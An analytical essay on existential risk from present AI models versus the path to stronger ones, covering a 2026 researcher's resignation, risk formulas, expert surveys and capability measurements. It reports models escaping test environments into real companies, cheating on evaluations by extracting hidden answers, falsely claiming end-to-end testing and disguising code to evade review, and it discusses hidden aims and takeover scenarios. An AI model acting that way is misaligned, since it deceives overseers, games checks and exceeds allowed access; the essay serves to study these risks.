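# The existential risk of current AI models and the risk of the path to stronger ones

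## What the two questions ask

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. One question is whether an existing AI model could do this. Another is whether companies could cause it by competing to build stronger models without a reliable way to align them. A person can answer no to the first question and yes to the second, as the person who gave the most widely quoted estimate of 2026 does.

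That estimate followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on the social network X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text), first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

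### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Coxon wrote almost entirely about systems that do not exist yet. "These will soon be superhuman systems," he warned, able to "hack anything" and to acquire "real power and resources". He reasoned from the rate of progress, saying that everyone had witnessed it and that it was not slowing. The thread, as quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, does mention one recent event. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests. Coxon called the attack a warning shot and thought it had made agreements between American companies to slow down more likely.

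In his most repeated sentence, he wrote that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", without giving a probability.

Coxon discussed present models in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said that models now recognise when someone is testing them and think about it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one. He also thought the summer's security incidents had made the danger evident. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity there vested, which weakens the charge that he was trying to raise its value, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

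Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI more capable than the most intelligent people) and was not clearly on track to get one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that the figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. It is also not a measurement, because the event has no precedent.

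Hubinger also wrote on X that "the risk from present models is low", according to a Sky News report carried by Manx Radio. His concern was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Hubinger thought it was coming faster than expected.

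He had held both views for some time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written under the name evhub (2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about alignment in the future. He said that if he had to act on the values of either Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, or a median human, after each had thought their values through under ideal conditions, he would probably pick the model's, though he thought it a close call.

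### How the coverage mixed them up

Hubinger's post with the 10% figure, which Maxwell (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, does not mention present models. The only clue to which AI Hubinger meant is the word "superintelligence" in the post's last sentence, so anyone who saw the figure without that sentence had to guess.

Some reporters then misattributed these claims. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability, which covers the decade to 2036, with Coxon's date and credited both to Coxon, although the summary underneath attributed each statement correctly. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the presenter Geoff Bennett also attributed the 10% to Coxon. Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims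 AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs as his own claim, and Forlini did not mention that Hubinger thought present models were low risk.

Maxwell did include that view, but in her opening sentence she added a condition to the 10%, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger's post lacks. An estimate without that condition already allows for the chance that companies or governments act in time, so an estimate that assumes they fail to act would normally be higher.

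Other headlines did not specify which AI they were about. Readers of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* could not tell from the titles whether the danger came from a product they already used. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that after some weeks of this coverage, a reader might understandably think that today's models were about to wipe out humanity.

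Several journalists kept the two questions separate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported a warning that the technology would soon be able to improve itself and would then become much harder to predict or control. It added that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat. Bennett misattributed the number, but he told his viewers that it referred to a much more capable future system, not to a chatbot out to kill everybody. Coxon attributed the size of the reaction to timing, Gizmodo reported, because his posts came soon after models had escaped from their test environments. Incidents involving present models thus led the public to take a claim about future ones more seriously. Whether those incidents are good evidence for the claim is a separate matter that needs an argument.

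### Models, agents and catastrophes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents already exist, but the future systems in these warnings are far more capable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development days after Coxon resigned. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the system he expects, which would complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, with more skill than the most capable humans.

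In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of that potential, which includes permanent loss of control over the future. Catastrophic harm is very large harm from which humanity could still recover.

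If someone used AI to design a virus that killed one person in ten, about 800 million people would die, more than in any war. That would be catastrophic harm, but the survivors could still rebuild, and it would become an existential catastrophe only if they never recovered. A world in which AI systems permanently held all power, and people could never again change course, would also be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

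The AI researcher Nathan Lambert complained in his newsletter, Interconnects, that people in this debate use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He gave Hubinger credit for at least being clear with "kill all humans". Hubinger's phrase is narrower than the philosophers' term because it leaves out futures in which people survive without control. If Hubinger's estimate for extinction alone is above 10%, his estimate for existential catastrophe must be at least as high.

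### Direct risk and trajectory risk

Direct risk is the chance that a particular existing model causes an existential catastrophe, either by its own actions or through how people use it. Trajectory risk is the chance that continued development, across all future models, leads to one. Different actions reduce the two risks. Withdrawing a dangerous model would remove its direct risk but leave the trajectory risk roughly unchanged. If every company stopped training new models, the trajectory risk would fall, but the direct risk from models already in use would stay the same.

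The definition of direct risk leaves two things for the speaker to settle. The first is which models count as existing. A company may have an internal model, which it uses but has not released, that is stronger than anything the public can try. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that a model it had begun training on 28 August was significantly more powerful than Astra, its best released model at the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger's phrase "present models" could include or exclude models of this kind. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) took it to mean "publicly available models", while Maxwell wrote more broadly of models that currently exist. The difference matters because employees at these companies see models that outsiders do not, and a low risk rating for a released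 model does not carry over to a stronger one still in training.

The other distinction is who does the harm. A misaligned model might act against the wishes of everyone who built or used it, or a person might use an obedient model as a weapon. Franzen thinks people using AI to kill one another is a much greater danger than AI killing people on its own. Better alignment helps against a misaligned model but much less against a murderous user, whose danger comes from a model faithfully doing what that user intends. An assessment therefore has to state its threat model, meaning who or what causes the harm and by which steps. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), for example, has a narrow threat model that excludes people who misuse a model. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions by the models Anthropic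 had deployed by summer 2025 would contribute substantially to later catastrophic outcomes.

Trajectory risk is harder to state as precisely because the models do not exist. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had interviewed Coxon, outlined the usual scenario for PBS. In it, models learn to train themselves, which researchers think is possible within a couple of years, then become much more powerful and learn to reject human commands. If they can also direct drones or robots, they might decide that their objectives do not require humans. Ramkumar presented this as a worst case to which researchers assign a probability, not as what they expect.

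Forlini objected that Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down to avoid the danger. This would be a strong objection to a claim of direct risk, but Coxon was describing a race, in which shutting down any one project would leave the others running.

Estimates of trajectory risk are also uncertain. Nolan recalled a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts that asked machine-learning researchers about the chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes. The typical respondent gave 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for a loss of human control over advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. It was twice as high, which suggests that the wording of the question affected the answers that much.

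### Four positions

With direct risk and trajectory risk apart, there are four positions a person can take.

Some people think neither risk is serious. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry, and criticised journalists for assuming that the people who make a technology must know best. He objects to the framing more than to any probability. His criticism is a good reason to check insiders' claims, but an interested party can still be right. The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the trajectory on technical grounds. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be enough. He notes that the companies answer that their models will work out the missing steps. Much of the disagreement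 therefore depends on how far AI systems can carry AI research by themselves.

Hubinger holds that only the path to stronger models poses a serious existential risk. He rates current models as low risk and mostly well aligned, but does not expect either judgement to hold automatically for a superintelligence.

The third logically possible position, that today's models might end humanity but later ones would not, is hard to defend, because someone who feared today's models that much would have little reason to trust stronger ones. Some people instead hold that AI's present and near-term harms are serious but the risk of extinction is not. Lambert, for example, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating, and he faults the leading companies for not watching their models closely enough.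 He accepts that AI helps to build AI, but expects smaller returns from this "lossy self-improvement" than Hubinger does, because the models remain weak at intuition and creativity and people still have to build them and allocate the resources.

Few people in the September debate argued that both risks are serious. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, came close. Posting in a personal capacity, he warned that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. In the same thread, he pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, but he did not call those models an existential danger. A reader who replied to Lambert's newsletter went further, arguing that the Hugging Face attack had demonstrated "substantial loss of control risks even at current capabilities". OpenAI's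 loss of control was temporary, since it did find the intrusions, though by Lambert's account some took weeks to find.

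## How small risks per model can add up along the path

Hubinger rates current models as low risk but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These judgements are consistent if the danger grows with each generation of models.

### The formula and an example

Let a generation be all the frontier models that companies build at roughly one level of capability. Let h₁ be the chance that the first generation causes an existential catastrophe, h₂ the chance that the second does, given that the first did not, and so on up to the nth. Statisticians call a conditional chance of this kind a hazard. Humanity survives the sequence only if it survives every generation, so the chances of survival multiply. The chance P of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is whatever remains:

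P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that h starts at 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000, and triples with each generation.

| Generation | Chance that this generation causes the catastrophe | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.40% |
| 5 | 0.81% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 2.43% | 3.6% |
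| 7 | 7.29% | 10.6% |
| 8 | 21.87% | 30.2% |

After eight generations, the total risk is about 30%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the last two. If companies stopped after the fifth, the total would be about 1.2%. If they built all eight but held the risk of each at 0.01%, the total would be about 0.08%.

All three paths begin with the same model, so its risk alone doesn't determine the total. The growth rate matters much more. If risk doubles with each generation instead of tripling, the total over eight generations is about 2.5%. If the first model is ten times as dangerous but risk doesn't grow over the next seven, the total is only 0.8%.

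The table also shows that a safety measure achieves little if it reaches only one early model. Removing all the risk from the first generation lowers the total from 30.18% to 30.17%, while removing it from the eighth lowers it to 10.6%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) criticises people who value risk reduction by cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. His criticism applies to anyone who uses the 30% to justify work that affects a single generation.

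The figure of 1.2% for stopping early holds only if the fifth generation's 0.81% already covers all the years in which people go on using it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast AI should advance, divides the hazard in two. "State hazard" comes from models that already exist, and it adds up month after month at a rate that depends on how capable they are. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Stopping removes only the step hazard, so the fifth generation would keep adding risk for as long as it stayed in use.

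### Correlation, learning and a safe record

The same few companies build successive generations by similar methods, so the risks are surely correlated. If one generation turns out harmless, the next is more likely to be harmless too. The formula allows for this because each h is conditional on the earlier generations having been safe. Filling it in with risks estimated separately for each model would be a mistake.

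Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that every generation is harmless and that every generation carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The first generation's risk is then 10%. In the second case, the chance of a catastrophe within eight generations is 83%, so the total risk is about 42%. Treating the generations as eight independent risks of 10% would give 57%, which is too high because either all of them are dangerous or none are. The formula also gives 42% if the observer updates h after each safe generation. It falls to 8.9% after one safe generation and to 2.9% after eight.

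In this example, the observer grew more confident of living in the harmless world, but no model became safer. Researchers who study AI agents face the same ambiguity. Agents appear to fail less often per minute of work the further they get into a task, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of hard and easy tasks would produce this pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task. The agents would fail most of the hard tasks early, leaving mainly easy ones.

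Someone who had lived through five safe generations could barely tell whether they were on the tripling path or the flat one, because the chance of no catastrophe by then is 98.8% on the first and 99.95% on the second. A safe record is good evidence against a hazard that is already high, since that would probably have caused a catastrophe by then, but it is very weak evidence against one that is low and rising. Researchers can learn more from near misses and tests, if alignment in one model carries over to a stronger one.

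Learning by developers lowers the total risk because it reduces the hazards themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research, at the pace it has during full-speed development, multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. In the tripling example, this nearly cancels the growth in hazard if generations arrive a year apart, and the total over eight generations is about 0.1%. If equally capable models arrive every four months instead, developers learn less between generations, and the total is just under 4%.

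Nobody knows whether the learning rate of 0.36 is close to right because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same rate and explains that it comes from fitting the model to a risk judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of losing control of AI during a full-speed takeoff (the period in which AI comes to surpass the top human experts) at 75%, and the model uses that figure as its reference case. The calculation therefore depends on one group's opinion. It also places three-quarters of the hazard in the second half of capability development, and the tripling example places even more there.

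In this model, a slower pace gives knowledge more time to grow before each new level, but the world also spends more months at each level and accumulates more state hazard. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra months increase it.

So learning lowers the total risk, while correlation and a safe record affect only how an observer should estimate it. But a safe record can indirectly raise the total risk if it makes companies careless about the next generation of models.

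### Carlsmith's chain of premises

No one can observe the hazard of a model that does not exist, so philosophers have tried to estimate the total by other routes. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would involve: 65%.
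2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
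6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He had specific doubts about the claims he gave lower numbers. On the third, he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do a lot to prevent it, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems unless a system was actively deceiving its developers. On the fourth, he expected quite a few smaller accidents first, so the claim holds only if people respond to them inadequately. He was pessimistic about that response, because the least responsible developers would go ahead and others would feel pressure to follow. On the fifth, he thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the end of human control.

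A reader who now considers the first two claims settled and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets about 10% instead of 5%. This update is rough, because whatever settled those claims probably also affects how likely the others are.

A known weakness of multiplying premises is that splitting an argument into more steps tends to push the answer down, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. Carlsmith checked this by rewriting the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the results ran from about 1% to about 40%. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, because a power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe without every premise being true. But he worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned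 about it, which could have pushed his estimate up.

Carlsmith's argument is compatible with the formula for generations, even though each extra step in his argument makes catastrophe less likely and each extra generation in the formula makes it more likely. A generation would have to meet a chain of conditions like his to cause a catastrophe, so an estimate of each h could include such a chain. The number of generations is then the number of times developers run the risk. Carlsmith's own premises are about all systems deployed before 2070 together, rather than any particular model.

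### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of these premises, and the paper describes four "survival stories" about how one could fail.

In two of these stories, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). In the other two, powerful AI arrives but humanity survives, either because the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy it (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it (oversight). The earlier example contained simplified versions of these stories. Stopping after the fifth generation is a plateau, and holding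 h at 0.01% is what successful alignment or oversight might look like.

The philosophers find a different difficulty in each story. A technical plateau would have to occur despite the money and talent now going into AI, and despite the possibility that AI systems will improve AI. A ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who each gain by continuing, although accidents might push them to agree. Alignment only requires a system to be indifferent to humans, but even an indifferent system might compete with people for resources or resist their control. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated.

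The last point depends on their horizon of a few thousand years. With two generations a year and a constant hazard of 0.01% each, the total risk reaches 50% after about 3,500 years. Lasting safety therefore requires the hazard to keep falling. If each generation were half as dangerous as the one before, starting at 0.01%, the total risk would never exceed 0.02%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the hazard would fall so smoothly, because they expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate as new capabilities appear. In the formula, a few dangerous generations can outweigh many safer ones.

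They calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the previous ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance of succeeding gets 6.25%. At 90% the result is one in 10,000, and at 10% it is about 66%. An "alignment fan", who gives 10% to a technical plateau, 20% to a ban, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight, gets 21.6%. Because the chances are multiplied, disagreements about each story can produce results that differ by a factor of thousands.

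None of these inputs is a measurement, so the table in their paper cannot show which answer is right. Their argument for a risk of at least 5% is more useful. If the chance of a plateau is at most 80%, anyone who puts the total below 5% must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. Optimists need to justify that confidence, and pessimists need to justify the calculation's assumption that powerful AI destroys humanity whenever all four stories fail. The philosophers acknowledge other ways to survive, such as a standoff between rival AI systems, but leave them out of the numbers. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, though not the loss of political control alone, so their total is not directly comparable with an estimate of extinction.

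### What experts were asked, and what they answered

Surveys collect estimates from many people instead of one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of its kind, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The medians were the same as in the group's 2022 survey, discussed earlier. They were 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and 10% when the question named human inability to control "future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The means were higher, at 16.2% and 19.4%. A new version of the first question, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

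No respondent saw more than one of these questions, so the gap between the medians does not show that any individual was inconsistent. The survey is also three years old, only 15% of the people contacted took part, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone a good forecaster. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower when they were given examples of the odds of rare events. Exposure to the arguments may also affect the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited familiarity with core safety concepts. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it does not reliably show how large the danger is.

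Newer studies mostly cover smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's reasoning between rounds and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest estimate, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, and it fell to 12% with pragmatic safeguards.

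The horizon here is five years rather than decades, but the outcome is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would more than $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths. A reader also can't combine the 18 risks into one total, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and caution that the outcomes are probably correlated. If each risk stood at 10%, the chance of at least one would be about 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together.

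Changing the threshold changes the answer enormously, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows. Its panel answered in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, the medians were far lower, and they depended on how quickly AI advanced by 2030:

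| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even this catastrophe would leave most people alive, so the chance of extinction should be lower still. As of March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

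The institute's panel places most of the risk after 2030, with models that nobody has built yet. But its median forecasts do not follow the pattern in the tripling example. If the medians in the rapid-progress row were one person's beliefs, they would imply a hazard of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. On that view, the danger begins when very capable AI arrives and then slowly declines. Some forecasters may still expect a steep rise that the medians don't show. In their written explanations, panel members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

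## What a present model would have to do to cause extinction

A single existing model could end humanity only if four conditions were met at once. It would need the ability to kill everyone or to overpower people permanently. It would need a lasting aim that led it to do so, or a person who told it to. It would need enough computers, money and physical means. Every human response would also have to fail, from the developer switching the model off to survivors rebuilding.

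The chance that all four conditions hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. So if a model falls far short on one condition, its direct risk is low regardless of the others. Multiplying four separate estimates would probably give too low a figure because the conditions are related. A model capable of planning an extinction would also be better at stealing money and evading its developers.

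### Why a severe attack falls short

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could kill every human being using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. As he explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they did not consider whether an AI would try. Their initial hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

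Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Humanity is too dispersed for the warheads to kill everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Pathogens were harder to rule out. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. To leave fewer than 4,000, a pathogen would have to reach everybody and spare fewer than one person in two million. His team concluded that a combination of engineered pathogens probably could come close to that, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but far more potent greenhouse gases could if an AI arranged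 the production of several hundred million tonnes of them without international monitors noticing.

The team therefore could not rule out extinction, but found that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarized the team's view that current AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to attack and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

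To cause extinction, a model would need to keep operating until no one was left. A pandemic that killed the people who run power stations and data centres would stop the AI that started it, probably long before the AI had found the last survivors.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* disputes that an AI would have to act quickly against people who could still resist. An AI that had already taken control could take as long as it liked, and past genocides show that whoever controls a population can kill it with simple technology. This is a good objection, because humanity's numbers and dispersal would protect it much less after a takeover than during a sudden attack. But the AI would still have to take control from armed states and keep it, using machines that could maintain themselves or people who continued to work for it. Permanent control would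 itself be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived.

### How long and how reliably models can work

Either route would take months or years, so the length of the tasks a model can complete matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by timing human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

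The GPT-5 figure comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Claude Opus 4.5 figure from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The Opus 4.6 estimate is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra estimate is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from the news site The Information.

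| Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (by September 2026) | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about seventeenfold in just over a year. METR changed its tasks during that time, so the ratio is rough, but this gap has clearly narrowed a lot. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

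The measurement became less precise as the models improved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved so many of the tasks that the benchmark could hardly be used to distinguish it from a much better model, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the task's rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating, so a single figure would have meant little.

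*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that needed judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a takeover would be more like these tasks than like programming, because nobody can automatically check whether a strategy against an unprecedented opponent is good.

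At least in 2025, models' reliability improved more slowly than the length of the tasks they could complete. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. Opus 4.5 could complete 27-minute tasks at that rate, even though the tasks it could complete half the time were twice as long as GPT-5's. A model that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer, who can throw away the failures, but much less useful for a secret plan, because a conspicuous failure would alert people.

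If a plan took 50 weeks and the model had a 5% chance each week of making a mistake that exposed it, the model would have about an 8% chance of finishing undetected. If the weekly chance of exposure were 50%, its chance of finishing undetected would be less than one in a quadrillion. But most mistakes would not expose the plan, and a model that noticed one could quietly try again. The plan's chance of success therefore depends on how often the model makes mistakes that people notice in time, which time horizons do not measure.

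Models also perform worse in ordinary work than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its index of general capability.

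Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published with the model in June, gives examples of what goes wrong. The model reported that a software release was healthy without checking it enough, and on another occasion said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. It also tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. This last example is the most relevant to direct risk because it involves evading human oversight, but the aim was only to get some code accepted.

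A year-long secret campaign therefore looks far beyond any model that outsiders have tested. This could change fairly soon, since Faisal reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a work week would become a work year in about 20 months. The trend covers tasks that have checkable answers and that models complete half the time, so it does not show when a model could run a campaign against people trying to stop it. Public tests also lag behind the models companies have. In July 2026, Anthropic was already using an unreleased model that it rated somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

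### Aims, access and dependence on people

There is less direct evidence about what models aim for. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and Anthropic's study of its internal workings suggested that it recognised them as transgressive, but it took them to complete a user's task. An extinction plan would need an aim that lasted. Developers don't normally change a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) while people are using it, so an aim that arose during one task would disappear when the task ended, unless the model left notes for later sessions or the aim was already in the weights and so in every copy.

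A model could have such an aim without anybody knowing, because if it hid the aim well, it would pass the tests. Anthropic therefore relies partly on evidence that its models are bad at hiding things. In its August 2026 risk report, which assesses how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm, Anthropic argued that they struggle to disguise their actions or to reason without writing their reasoning down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) accepted that this was probably true for now, but pointed out that the evidence came from evaluations, in which a model with strong covert abilities might conceal them.

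Among these conditions, models have made the clearest progress on access to computers, apart from task length. On tests of skills such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Models have also broken into real companies' systems during tests, as a later section describes. A model that can break into computers can probably also steal money, which it can use to buy services or pay people who don't know who they are working for.

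Breaking into a company does not give a model a safe place to run. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and an escaped copy would have to use them for a long time without their owners noticing the cost. People also supply the electricity, repair the cooling systems and manufacture replacement chips. To outlast humanity, a model would need machines that could do all of this. Robots are not close to that, and AI is not yet speeding up their development much. According to thezvi, one person Anthropic interviewed for the August report estimated that AI was accelerating robotics research by about 10%.

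AI's dependence on human workers is the strongest reason to think that no present model could cause extinction by itself. It is weaker protection against a permanent takeover, because an AI in control could keep the people who run the power stations alive and force them to continue working. Present models are far from having that much control over anyone, but progress in software could bring them closer even without advances in robotics.

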